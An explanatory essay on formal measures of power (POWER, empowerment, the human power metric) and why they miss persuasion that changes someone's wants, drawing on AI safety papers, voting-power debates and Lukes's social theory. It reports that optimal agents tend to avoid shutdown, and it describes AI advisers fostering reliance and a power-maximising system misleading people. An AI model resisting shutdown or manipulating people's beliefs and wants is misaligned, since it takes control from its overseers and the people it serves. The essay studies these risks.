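# Power over what others want and believe, and why formal measures of power miss it

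## What do formal measures of power count?

AI safety researchers have written several formulas for power, mainly to detect when a machine is gaining it or people are losing it. The formulas score how much an agent could bring about from its current position, across many possible goals or outcomes. These scores can miss the effects of persuasion. Suppose a woman inherits a house, and her brother wants her to sell it. He talks to her for most of a year about the damp and the lonely winters, without hiding the deeds or scaring off her lawyer, until she wants to sell too. She could still keep the house as easily as before, so a measure of what she is able to do gives her the same score in December as in January, even though her brother has brought about the choice he wanted.

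The brother is the influencer, the agent who changes someone else's goals or beliefs, and his sister is the target. The influencer could also be an advertiser, a government or a chatbot. The brother may have done nothing wrong, since the house may really be damp, but he affected the outcome in a way that a count of his sister's options leaves out.

The formulas cover many goals because power is supposed to be an ability, something a person has whatever she happens to want. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. On this definition, money is power because it helps with so many things, and a person under physical restraint has little power because most goals become harder for her. *Empowerment*, a survey by Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), uses the example of a corkscrew. Most people would say it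 is better to own one than not, even with no bottle to open, and they can say so without working out how their lives would go in each case.

Scoring power by a single goal gives odd results. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only goal is to be in an inescapable dead end, an agent stuck there gets the highest possible score. So researchers usually fix a goal distribution in advance, meaning a weighted set of possible goals, and score success across all of it. Any such measure is a goal-averaging measure, whether it takes an average or a sum.

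### Decision models in brief

The formulas use the same few terms. A state describes everything the model includes about the situation at one moment, for example that she owns the house and nobody has made an offer. An action is something the agent can do in a state. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. A reward function represents what the agent wants by giving each state a number. Some models instead use a simpler goal, a set of states the agent wants to reach.

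A Markov decision process combines the states, the actions, a reward function, and the probability of each next state given the present state and the action. ("Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the present state.) Most such models also have a discount rate γ between 0 and 1. A reward that comes one step later is worth γ times as much.

Turner and colleagues begin with a decision process without a reward function. This lets them hold the world fixed and see how well an agent could do under different reward functions. It also makes the world and the agent's wants separate parts of the model.

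### POWER

The measure that Turner and colleagues built on this is POWER, always in capitals. For a reward function R, let V\*(s) be the best attainable value at state s, which is the total discounted reward that an agent would collect from s if it followed the best possible policy. Then

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front normalises the result, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

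Suppose every state has a reward drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. If the agent has one lasting option, its average reward is 1/2. If it has two, it takes the better one, and the larger of two draws is 2/3 on average. With three lasting options the average is 3/4, and with k it is k/(k + 1). The sister with her house has two, so she scores 2/3. If her brother had secretly sold the house himself, she would score 1/2. Someone with no choice still scores 1/2 because even a dead end yields some reward on average, and the scores are meaningful only when compared with each other.

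Turner and colleagues defined POWER to prove a theorem about machines. They showed that in decision processes with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often includes avoiding shutdown. Their work ran from 2019 to 2021, and *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extended the theorems to a wide range of decision procedures that are not optimal. The work is no longer recent, but its concept of power is still the standard one. Its main definition has an obvious weakness as a measure of *human* power, because it assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, and people do not always find it.

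### Empowerment

An older measure does without goals altogether. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), were thinking about animals as much as machines. Sugar around a bacterium, rank in a group of chimpanzees and money in a bank account all seem to be good for their owners in the same way, since each of them opens up more possibilities. Klyubin and colleagues looked for one quantity behind all three, and took it from the theory of communication:

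Empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(A; S′)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S′ is what the agent's sensors register afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how much someone who saw only S′ would learn, on average, about which actions the agent had taken. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the agent's actions make no difference that it can perceive, its empowerment is zero.

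When every action has one certain result, the formula depends only on how many distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. An agent that can reach k outcomes has log₂ k bits of empowerment, so two outcomes give 1 bit and eight give 3. The sister has 1 bit. Because the formula takes a maximum, it measures the influence an agent could have, regardless of what the agent actually does. Salge and colleagues consider the measure's independence from any task a virtue. Researchers still use empowerment. For example, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) defines it as influence over one's own future.

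Turner and colleagues criticized empowerment because the user has to choose how many steps ahead to look, and in one of their toy worlds the score depends on whether that number is odd or even. A more serious problem is that empowerment fully counts influence over things nobody cares about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example. A person might have any one of four goals, and a board of seven switches has no bearing on any of them. An assistant can either keep the switches working and block the way to the goals, or freeze the switches and open the way.

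Suppose the person has three steps. When the switches work, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. When the way to the goals is open, there are only 13 histories, or about 3.7 bits, because she either reaches one of four goals at one of the three steps or never reaches any. Empowerment is therefore much higher when she has the useless switches than when she can get whatever she wants.

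### The human power metric

The human power metric puts goals back in, and it is the current form of the idea that POWER made precise. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed the first version. A year later they derived a similar formula from a list of axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). A goal, for them, is a set of states that the person would like the world to be in. For each goal g they define a capability C(g), the probability that the person would attain g if she were pursuing it, with a discount for delay. Then

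Human power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals g, of C(g)^ζ

If she can attain k different goals for certain, and we ignore the discount, each capability is 1 and the result is log₂ k bits. For the sister, k is 2, so she again has 1 bit.

The exponent ζ (zeta), which is larger than 1, makes reliable options count for more than chancy ones. Heitzig and Potham suggest setting it to 2. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses can reach four outcomes, each with a capability of 1/2. With ζ at 2, these add up to 4 × (1/2)² = 1, which is 0 bits. That seems right, since she can't guarantee any outcome.

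The logarithm follows from another axiom, that power over unrelated matters should add up. If the sister can also choose freely between two jobs, she can attain four combinations of house and job. That gives her 2 bits of power, 1 from the choice of house and 1 from the choice of job.

One difference between the metric and both POWER and empowerment is that it uses a model of how people really decide. In the 2025 version, the person acts partly from habit and partly by deliberate choice, which sometimes goes wrong. The 2026 version accepts any model of how she would behave given a goal, including her mistakes. An option therefore adds less to her score if she would handle it badly.

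The difference becomes large when there are many options. In the table, each option always leads to a different lasting outcome, the rewards used to calculate POWER are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and delay doesn't matter. The last column is for a person who makes mistakes but is about 20 times as likely to pick the option she is aiming for as any particular wrong one (ζ = 2).

| Options | POWER | Empowerment, in bits | Human power metric, perfect chooser, in bits | Human power metric, error-prone chooser, in bits |
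|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 19 | 0.95 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 2.40 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 6.64 | 6.64 | 1.51 |

More options are always better for the perfect chooser, but the error-prone chooser's score peaks at 19 and then falls, because with a hundred options she mostly ends up with something she didn't want. Her score depends on how her mistakes are modelled, so a bad model will give an unreliable score.

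The other feature is that the measure sums over the goals a person *might* have, without guessing which ones she does have. To score the sister, an AI system needs a model of what she would do if she wanted to keep the house and what she would do if she wanted to sell it, but not an estimate of which she wants. POWER doesn't require a guess either, but it averages over goals, so adding unattainable ones lowers it. Adding them leaves the sum unchanged, as one of the axioms requires. This suits a measure meant for people, because many of their possible goals are unattainable.

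Ruiz-Serra and colleagues ranked the states in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, by empowerment and by a quantity that rises with the human power metric. Every outcome was a possible goal, so the switchboard problem could not arise. The average rank correlation was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order every time, so the two kinds of measure are related but not interchangeable.

The human power metric also has a weakness, because its result depends on how somebody writes the list of goals. Suppose "keep the house" is replaced with "keep it and live in it", "keep it and rent it out" and "keep it and leave it empty". The sister can attain all three, and she can still sell the house, so she now has four attainable goals instead of two. Her measured power rises from 1 bit to 2, though nothing in her life has changed. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the problem and suggest in an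 appendix that the goals be derived from the states of the model instead.

They avoid guessing at people's actual goals because goals change, behaviour doesn't fully reveal them, and predictions about them are bound to be uncertain. These are good reasons to distrust a machine's confident predictions of what someone wants. But they treat changing goals as a problem for whoever is trying to learn them, and the brother changed her goals on purpose by talking to her for a year. The sum includes both keeping and selling, regardless of which she now prefers or who led her to prefer it.

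## Why do they miss a change in what someone wants?

A smaller example than the house lets us check every number. Ben eats at a canteen that serves soup, rice and fish. He takes whichever he wants, and nothing runs out. His colleague Ana knows him well enough to make him want any of the three by praising it on the way downstairs. Today Ben left his desk wanting soup. Ana wanted him to have the fish, so she praised it, and by the time he reached the counter he wanted the fish and took it.

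### Ben's score

Before Ana speaks, Ben can get any of the three lunches with certainty, so his POWER is 3/4. If the three lunches are also his possible goals, his empowerment and his score on the human power metric are both log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

Ben's three scores are the same after Ana has spoken, because he is at the counter with three lunches in front of him and would still get any of them if he wanted it.

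On another day, Ana orders the fish for Ben without talking to him first, and the canteen doesn't allow changes. Ben has only one possible lunch left, so his POWER drops to 1/2 and his other two scores drop to 0 bits. On both days Ana decided that Ben would eat fish, and he did, but his scores change only when she orders for him.

The reason has nothing to do with lunch, and it fits into a short argument:

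1. To calculate a goal-averaging measure for Ben, we need the actions open to him, their consequences and a fixed set of possible goals. For the human power metric, we also need a model of how he would act on each goal.
2. Ben's actual goal is not one of these inputs.
3. So if two situations differ only in Ben's actual goal, he has the same score in both.
4. Ana's talk changed only his actual goal, so it left his score alone.

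The reward function in the formula for POWER is no exception to step 2, because it stands for each possible reward function in turn, not for what Ben wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with the human power metric in a model where the person's goal is set before the interaction starts and doesn't change during it. This suits their purpose of working out how much an observer could learn about the goal, but it rules out Ana's conversation on the stairs by assumption.

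Including Ben's wants in the description of the state doesn't help either. Suppose the model has one state for "at the counter, wanting soup" and another for "at the counter, wanting fish". Ben can reach three lunches from either, and we still assume, for every reward function, that he does whatever is best for that function, even if it isn't his. So he scores 3/4 in both states. To apply the human power metric, we would have to imagine that Ben wants fish but pursues soup and gets it.

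The weak point in the argument is step 4, because real persuasion often has side effects. If Ana talks for so long that the soup counter closes, Ben's POWER falls to 2/3, though a fire drill would have had the same effect. The score can also change later, when the target acts on the new goal. Once the sister signs the sale, she can no longer keep the house, and her power over that choice drops from 1 bit to 0. But it would drop by the same amount if selling had been her own idea and her brother had never said a word. (One could also let the goal distribution follow Ben's actual goals, which contradicts step 1 and brings problems of its own.)

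### Ana's score

Perhaps we should calculate Ana's POWER instead. She is an agent too, so we can give her the random rewards for what ends up on Ben's tray.

Her score depends on how the model treats Ben. If he takes the soup no matter what she does, she can reach only one outcome, and her POWER is 1/2. If his choice responds to her, she can get soup, rice or fish onto the tray by praising it. With a discount rate near 1, the minute on the stairs hardly matters compared with the lasting outcome, and her POWER is 3/4. So her influence raises her own score when the model includes Ben's response.

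It raises her score only as control over lunch, however. She would also get 3/4 if she could order for him.

| | Ben's POWER | Ben's empowerment and human power metric, in bits | Ana's POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana has no influence | 3/4 | 1.58 | 1/2 |
| Ana can change what Ben wants | 3/4 | 1.58 | 3/4 |
| Ana can order for Ben | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |

The middle row is odd because there is only one lunch, yet both people have the score of someone who decides alone what it will be. Two people can gain power together, for instance by trading, but then there is more than one thing to share. If Ana wants fish and Ben wants rice, Ana's 3/4 depends on fish arriving and Ben's 3/4 depends on rice arriving, but only one of them can arrive.

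Each score is correct by its definition, but the two can't both describe the same situation because they rest on different assumptions about Ben's goal. When we calculate Ben's score, we assume that he wants rice throughout, so Ana's talk has no effect. When we calculate Ana's, we assume that her talk changes what he wants. Ana's score should be 1/2 if Ben's goal is fixed. If she can change it, the 3/4 we gave Ben applies only to someone whose goal is firmer than his.

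The order of events makes this stranger. When two people can both flip a light switch, whoever flips it last decides whether the light is on. Ben acts last and nobody blocks his way to the counter, so he should have all the control, but Ana still decides the lunch from the stairs.

Even Ana's gain disappears under the human power metric if she is one of the humans being scored. To score one person, Heitzig and Potham average everyone else's behaviour over all the goals those others might have. In Ana's case, Ben might want soup, rice or fish, and we can give each goal equal weight. Ana can change which one he wants, but the average covers the same three goals with the same weights whatever she says. The probability that he takes the fish is therefore 1/3 whether she praises it or keeps quiet, and her capability for each lunch stays at 1/3 however persuasive she is. If she could order for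 him, each capability would be 1, so the metric counts her ability to order Ben's lunch but not her ability to change what he wants.

Heitzig and Potham write in their conclusion that they did not investigate people's capability to influence *other* people's capability and power. They think this needs game theory together with empirical work on how people really decide. The gap they describe doesn't quite cover Ana's case, because she leaves Ben's capability as it was and changes what he does with it.

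### What Ben believes

Talk can also change what Ben believes without changing what he wants for lunch. The measures give different results in this case, so beliefs need separate treatment.

Suppose the lunches come in closed boxes, and Ana swaps the labels on the rice and the fish. Ben's POWER is still 3/4. His best way to get rice is now to take the box marked "fish", and POWER is calculated as if he would do that, although he has no way of knowing he should. His empowerment is also unchanged, because three boxes still lead to three outcomes.

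The human power metric can give a different result, because it uses a model of how Ben actually behaves. If he wants soup he gets soup, but if he wants rice he gets fish, and if he wants fish he gets rice. His capabilities are therefore 1, 0 and 0, and log₂ 1 is 0 bits, the same score he had when Ana ordered for him. So a measure can count deception as a serious loss of power if it models behaviour realistically, but not if it assumes optimal action, because that assumption ignores false beliefs.

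Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a result that generalises the label trick. Suppose that Ana shifts all three labels along by one, so that Ben never gets what he is after. An onlooker who knew about the shift could still work out Ben's goal from his tray, because fish would always mean that he had wanted, say, rice. The tray carries just as much information about his goal as before. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that rewiring an interface in this way leaves the information unchanged while every probability of success falls to zero. Information measures are therefore no protection against this kind of deception. (The human power metric runs into trouble of its own here, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Heitzig and Potham avoid that by requiring every state to count as the attainment of some goal.)

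In the 2025 version of their metric, Heitzig and Potham separate a person's beliefs about other people from what those people will really do. The AI system uses her beliefs to predict how she will act, then uses the other people's real behaviour to work out whether she would succeed. A false belief lowers her score only if it makes her fail, and a useful one can raise it. For example, two fishermen might each limit their catch because each wrongly thinks the other would retaliate, and the fish stock lasts as a result. Heitzig and Potham accept that a system maximising their metric might mislead people about one another in such cases. They suggest penalising the gap between what people expect of each other and what the system expects of them.

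The line between beliefs and wants is also less clear than the closed boxes make it look. Suppose Ana tells Ben the fish came in this morning, when it has been in the freezer since March, and he now wants it because of what she said. If the goals on the list are dishes, his score doesn't change, since he would get any dish he wanted. If the list includes "eat something fresh", his capability for that goal falls from 1 to 0, because he would pick the fish. Whether the measure detects her lie therefore depends on how somebody wrote the list. A lot of ordinary persuasion is similarly hard to classify. The brother talked about damp, and even his sister would find it hard to say whether he changed her mind about a fact or about what she wanted from a house.

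Talk can also get Ben into the habit of following it. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models an AI adviser that can only send messages. A fraction ε (epsilon) of the person's behaviour follows the advice, and the rest follows the person's own plan. The fraction grows as the adviser cultivates reliance and shrinks when it stops. Oberman's example is someone who starts by asking an assistant for driving directions, stops checking them because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone.

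Oberman defines a person's power as what she can guarantee herself, under any given utility function, whatever the adviser says. Oberman doesn't use POWER for this, partly because it needs a distribution over reward functions and the person in the model has only one utility function. In the lunch example, if Ben does as Ana says on a quarter of days, he can guarantee the lunch he wants on the other three quarters. If he does as she says on half of them, he can guarantee it only half the time. So talk alone does lower the target's score on this measure. Oberman proves that more reliance on the adviser never raises what the person can guarantee, provided that the adviser can recommend anything the person could have done anyway.

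But Ben's goal stays the same throughout. Oberman calls this loss "goals intact and hands tied" and contrasts it with "hands free and aim moved", which is what Ana did on the stairs. The paper covers only the first kind and leaves changes in what the person wants to future work, which is striking because the adviser it studies can act only by talking.

### Is ability supposed to depend on preferences?

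The best defence of the measures is that they are right about Ben. His power didn't change, because he can still have the soup. He just doesn't want it. If a measure rated people as less powerful whenever they lost interest in an option, it would treat not wanting to do something as being unable to do it.

Economists and political scientists have already had this argument about voting. A voting power index measures how often each member's vote could decide the result. The Penrose-Banzhaf index, one of the two best known, is calculated as if everyone else voted by tossing a coin. Take a committee with a chair and two ordinary members, Dora and Emil, where a motion needs the chair's vote and at least one other. The chair's vote is decisive unless Dora and Emil both vote no, so the chair scores 3/4. Dora's vote is decisive only if the chair votes yes and Emil votes no, so she scores 1/4, and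 so does Emil. The calculation leaves out the members' opinions. In the 1990s, critics who studied decisions in the European Union objected to this, and some researchers responded with indices that took account of what the voters wanted.

In *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, Braham and Holler (2005) argued that a measure of someone's power must leave out that person's preferences, because power is the ability to affect outcomes. They locate power in the "game form", which includes the players, the moves open to each and the results, but not anyone's preferences. They imagine Robinson Crusoe choosing between reading *Treasure Island* and watching a Wagner opera. Even if he hates Wagner, he is able to watch the opera, just as salt is soluble even if it never gets wet. Turner and colleagues are on the same side, since they took their definition of POWER from philosophers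 who treat power as an ability.

It is risky to include a person's own preferences in a measure of her power, as a story from Napel and Widgrén, who are opponents of Braham and Holler, shows. In *Power Measurement as Sensitivity Analysis* (2004), they criticise an index based on how close decisions come to what a player wants. They describe a group of boys who vote each afternoon on what to do, with a leader who makes the proposals. The leader's little brother comes along but has no vote. He often gets the afternoon he wanted because he tends to like what his brother likes, but he has no power. Such an index would be just as wrong about Ben. Ana persuaded him to want fish and he got fish, so the index would count him as someone who gets his way.

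So Braham and Holler have a good point about Ben. Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, replied that *other* people's preferences are different, because they determine which outcomes a player can really choose between. Suppose the committee's chair wins Emil over so completely that he always votes with the chair. Dora's vote used to be decisive when the chair voted yes and Emil voted no. That never happens now, so her power falls from 1/4 to 0. The chair now decides every motion, so the chair's power rises from 3/4 to 1.

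Emil's score is still 1/4. To calculate it, we leave out his preferences, as Braham and Holler require, and count how often the chair votes yes and Dora votes no. The chair changed Emil's mind, yet Emil's score is the same as before, while the chair's has risen and Dora's has fallen to zero. The lunch example works the same way, with one person fewer.

Napel and Widgrén add that a player's own preferences can matter, because others react to them. Their example is Muammar Gaddafi, then the ruler of Libya. What he could get for his oil money depended on what other governments thought he would do with imported chemicals and machine parts, and when he changed his mind, his options changed too. A change in what someone wants can therefore affect her score indirectly, if other people find out and treat her differently, but this doesn't happen in the canteen example.

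Napel and Widgrén also dispute the line between "can't" and "doesn't want to". Braham and Holler allow that a real phobia can remove an option. Someone who is terrified of lifts can't take the lift, whereas someone who prefers the stairs for exercise can. But an aversion can have any strength, and Napel and Widgrén see no point at which it turns from a preference into an inability. If Ana put Ben off soup so badly that he couldn't bring himself to order it, he would have two lunches left, with a POWER of 2/3 and 1 bit on the other measures. If she only made him like fish a good deal more, which is a more everyday kind of influence, he would stay at 3/4 and 1.58 bits. His score has to jump somewhere between these cases, and it is hard to say where.

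The two sides agreed on more than their titles suggest. Both hold that power concerns the outcomes a person can affect, not how much she enjoys them. Napel and Widgrén also agree that preferences should sometimes be left out of the calculation. When choosing fair voting weights for the Council of the European Union, for example, countries' present preferences shouldn't matter, because they may change after the next election. But it would be silly to ignore them when forecasting one country's influence over the next few years.

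This defence justifies Ben's 3/4 as a measure of what he could get if he tried, which is what someone comparing canteens or constitutions wants to know. But someone may still have gained power over him. Braham and Holler's principle keeps Ben's preferences out of his own score, and it gives no reason to leave Ana's ability to change them out of hers. If power is the ability to affect outcomes, and Ana can make Ben want fish, then his wanting it seems to be one of the outcomes she can affect.

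The trouble is that the lunch model doesn't list it as one. Its outcomes are trays of food, and what is on the tray depends only on what Ben orders, so if we stick to the game form, Ana's words have no effect on anything. To get her up to 3/4, we had to add a model of how Ben's preferences respond to her. That takes us over to Napel and Widgrén's side of the dispute, and even there we only credit her with the lunch. (Whether a repaired measure could credit her with the change in Ben himself is a separate problem.)

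Napel and Widgrén nearly identify the problem themselves. On their account, a player is powerful if acting differently would have changed the outcome, and one way to test this is to suppose that the player's preferences change. They mention in brackets that a lobbyist might cause such a change. If a change in a legislator's preferences changes the outcome a lot, the legislator gets a high score. The lobbyist gets no score, because the lobbyist isn't one of the players in the model.

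## What do social theorists mean by power over desires?

Social theorists' accounts of power do cover someone like the lobbyist. These accounts grew out of an argument that began in the 1950s about who ran American cities and what would count as evidence that anybody did. Most later writers build on or attack the account in *Power* (Lukes, 2005). Steven Lukes, a British social theorist, first published this short book in 1974, and the 2005 edition reprints it almost unchanged and adds two long chapters reconsidering it.

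### Winning decisions and keeping things off the agenda

Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wanted to test the claim that a small elite ran American cities. He studied decisions in New Haven on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. For each decision, he recorded who had proposed the plan that passed, who had blocked someone else's plan and whose proposals had failed. He counted the people with the highest share of successes as the most influential. Different people won in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite was in charge.

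Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method covers only open fights. Someone who can keep a proposal from ever reaching the council doesn't need to defeat it there. They described how the mayor and business leaders in Baltimore kept the demands of poor black residents from becoming threatening political issues, for instance by making well-chosen appointments and setting up task forces.

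Formal measures can, in principle, register both kinds of power, because both put something out of people's reach. If the council will never discuss clean air, the residents can attain one fewer goal. But Bachrach and Baratz still looked for a grievance, even a private one. In their view, researchers who found no grievance should presume that people agreed with the status quo. They left open whether the agreement was genuine, which they thought was perhaps a problem for a philosopher.

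### Lukes's third dimension

Lukes argued that a powerful person can make others do what they don't want to do, but can also determine what they want, which he called "the supreme exercise of power". This is the third dimension of power, securing compliance by shaping what people perceive, believe and want. The other two are winning open conflicts and controlling the agenda. The means of shaping people's views and desires are mostly ordinary, such as control of information, the mass media and the way people bring up children. People may then accept a low position because they can imagine no alternative, think it natural, or value it as God's will. Only in the last case have their values clearly changed, since the other two could come about through beliefs alone.

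There may be no visible conflict because power has already shaped what people want. Lukes points out that Dahl knew this. In his book on New Haven, Dahl says that leaders shape voters' preferences as well as respond to them, but his method could not capture this because it measured power by who won against opposition.

Any claim that someone exercised power includes a claim about what would have happened otherwise, and open conflict helps researchers establish that second claim. If Ben is asking for soup when Ana orders him the fish, we know what he would have eaten without her. But if he already wants fish when he arrives at the counter, we need some other reason to think he would have wanted soup if Ana had kept quiet. Lukes accepts that researchers must provide such a reason, and says they must also show how the influencer brought about the change.

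Lukes also needed a way to pick out the cases that matter, because people affect each other all the time. In 1974 he wrote that A exercises power over B when A affects B in a way that goes against B's interests. But if A has led B to want something harmful, B's stated wants can't show what those interests are. So Lukes appealed to "real interests", which people have whether or not they recognise them. To stop the powerful from declaring what these are, he said that B identifies them by choosing under conditions of "relative autonomy" and independently of A's power.

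In the 2005 chapters, Lukes calls that definition of power a mistake. He argues that power is a capacity, so someone can have it without using it, and that it can serve the interests of the people subject to it. He says that his subject had been domination, which is only one kind of power, and that he had wrongly treated each person as having a single set of interests. On the revised account, the brother may have had power over his sister even if selling the house was good for her, and whether he dominated her is a separate question.

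Lukes still holds that power has a third dimension. He listed all three dimensions in an interview for a Geneva Graduate Institute podcast. In a piece on the website Circus Bazaar, he asks why anyone who could see power in three dimensions would settle for one or two, and says that the changes under way in the world call for more work on the third.

### Dirty air in Indiana and coal in Appalachia

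The main example in the original book is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Crenson wanted to know why some American cities had ignored their dirty air for so long. He compared two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana with similar populations and equally bad air. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, and Gary waited until 1962. East Chicago had several steel companies, whereas US Steel had built Gary and dominated it. Gary also had a strong party organisation, which East Chicago lacked when it passed its controls.

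US Steel did very little, and for years its reputation alone was enough to keep anyone from raising the issue of pollution. When activists did approach the company, its executives agreed that pollution was terrible, then neither helped nor fought them. One activist later said that a fight might at least have got something done. Crenson then analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that pollution tended not to become a live issue where industry had a reputation for power.

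East Chicago suggests what Gary might have done with a less dominant employer, but the two cities also differed in party organisation, so the comparison is imperfect. The study is weak evidence about desires. Its interviews in the 51 cities were with leaders, and residents who hated the smoke but thought it useless to complain would have behaved just as Gary's did. Lukes himself puts the study on the borderline between agenda control and his third dimension. He also assumes that people would rather not be poisoned, which is a safe assumption as long as clean air doesn't mean losing their jobs.

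John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) comes closer to desires. Gaventa studied a coal valley on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a British-owned company had acquired most of the land in the late nineteenth century and the mining families had stayed poor. He wanted to explain why they so rarely rebelled. He looked for each of Lukes's three dimensions, using historical records, interviews and time he spent with the valley's community groups. He concluded that people who challenged the company or their own union's leaders lost, that others stopped raising complaints because they expected to lose too, and that over the decades this expectation turned into a sense that the situation was normal. When the balance of power shifted, some of them began to protest again.

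A history like this can show the order of events, which a comparison of two towns at one time can't. It also suggests a mechanism, since people could plausibly learn to want less after repeated defeat. But nobody recorded what the families wanted before the company came, and there was no similar valley without the company to compare with theirs. Fear would also explain much of the silence. The anthropologist and political scientist James Scott, who doubts that the powerful often manage to shape desires, agreed that Gaventa's book supports the idea. But according to Lukes, Scott thought the book lacked an account of the resistance people keep hidden.

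### Who decides what people really want?

The political scientist Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, objected that if researchers may decide what a social class's real interests are, they can dismiss any disagreement from its members as "false class consciousness", and nothing the members do could prove the researchers wrong.

Lukes replies that evidence exists, although it is indirect and never conclusive. Researchers can observe what people do when control loosens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when a way out appears. In India, large numbers of Untouchables converted at various times to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality and offered an escape from caste, although outsiders often thought the caste system rested on a real consensus.

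The sociologist Ted Benton objected that the observer still chooses the conditions under which a person's preferences count as her own. It is unclear how much of A's power must be gone before we believe B, or what to conclude if someone else has started to influence her in the meantime. If B could only have escaped A's power through a completely different upbringing, it isn't clear that the person making the imagined choice is still B. Baumann and Cramer (2017), in *Power, Soft or Deep?*, add that the test is circular. Power has shaped people's preferences if they had no genuine choice, and they had no genuine choice if power was shaping their preferences.

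In 2005 Lukes conceded that there is no single correct list of real interests. Their content depends on what the researcher is trying to explain, and might be material interests or the basic capabilities that any human life needs. If Gary's steelworkers had to choose between clean air and work, they had a real interest in not facing that choice, and avoiding it would have required pollution controls across the whole country. But Lukes still allows an observer to judge other people's interests from outside. Anyone who says that another person was misled is making a judgement that the misled person doesn't yet share, and he sees nothing especially arrogant in that. He now uses "false consciousness" to mean the effects of a power to mislead.

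Lukes has a better example than the Czechs in the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's report on women's groups in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, whose members quickly stopped valuing the traditions of deference they had once thought good. A women's group influences its members too, and Lukes concedes that the example is convincing only if nobody was putting new pressure on them.

The objections weaken claims about harm much more than claims about influence. We could find out whether Ana changes what Ben wants by comparing the days when she talks to him with the days when she doesn't, without any theory of which lunch is good for him. We would need such a theory to say that she worked against his interests.

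### Consent as a performance

Scott objects, in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), that many people who seem to consent are pretending. Slaves, serfs and Untouchables had good reason to flatter their masters in public. Among themselves they spoke differently, and they also hid criticism in jokes, songs and folktales. Scott quotes an Ethiopian proverb about a wise peasant who bows low to the great lord while silently farting. He also notes that slaves and peasants rebelled fairly often and nearly always lost, so if they misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful.

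Lukes answers that Scott took his evidence mainly from places where coercion was open and people could talk in private, which is where we would most expect them to feign consent. This evidence doesn't show that nobody consents sincerely elsewhere, and Lukes asks about "all the unwise peasants". Scott himself allowed some exceptions, such as people who hope to rise in the system. The same person may also resent some parts of an arrangement and believe in others.

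The economist Timur Kuran called this pretence preference falsification, which means misstating what you want because of social pressure. His work also shows how misleading a sudden change in public behaviour can be. Imagine ten villagers who all privately want their landlord gone. One will say so whatever happens. The other nine will speak only after 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 people have spoken, respectively, so one villager complains and the rest stay quiet. Now suppose one of the two who needed 2 becomes slightly braver and needs only 1. She joins the first, the two of them bring in a third, and soon all ten are complaining. This would look like a political awakening, even though nobody's opinion of the landlord has changed.

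This is awkward for Lukes, because his best evidence is what people do when control loosens. If Czechs spoke up in 1968, that suggests their earlier consent wasn't genuine, but it doesn't show whether the regime had shaped their desires or merely frightened them, and fear is the kind of power that a count of options can detect. A very quick change even makes fear the likelier explanation, since desires that took a lifetime to form would probably take longer to change. To distinguish the two, a researcher needs to know what people wanted in private while they were still under pressure.

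### Is there anyone there before the influence?

Michel Foucault, the French philosopher and historian, argued in the 1970s that power helps to form a person, including her sense of what is normal in health, sanity and sex, rather than acting on someone already complete. If power forms her entirely, the question of what she would have wanted without it has no answer, because she would not exist without it.

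Lukes thinks this extreme version makes resistance impossible to understand and leaves Foucault no basis for his criticism of prisons and clinics. Foucault later backed away from this version. Lukes also borrows an example from the philosopher Charles Taylor. We mostly come to like the foods we ate as children, and if that counted as domination by our culture, the word "domination" would no longer distinguish anything.

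The objection is strongest against comparisons with a self that nobody has influenced. Ben's family and country made him who he is, and we can still ask what he would have wanted today if Ana had said nothing on the stairs. With influences that last from birth, the question may have no good answer. (Which comparison to use is a general problem, and it arises for short influences as well.)

Clarissa Hayward, a political scientist, questions whether anyone has to be doing the influencing. Her example in *Nobody to Shoot?*, a written dialogue with Lukes, is American housing. From the 1930s the Federal Housing Administration guaranteed home loans to white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods. Up to the early 1960s, less than 2 percent of the mortgages it insured went to African Americans. Besides giving white families an advantage, the programme gave them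 new interests in protecting property values and keeping their suburbs as they were. Decades after the rule ended, homeowners were still acting on those interests without anyone having to persuade them.

Hayward wants to call this power, since people made the rules and could change them. Lukes prefers to reserve the word for agents who could have acted otherwise, because officials can too easily blame "the system", as he thinks they did after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. Hayward replies that looking only for culprits excuses everyone else. They agree about who is disadvantaged but disagree about where the power comes from.

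### Definitions that don't mention interests

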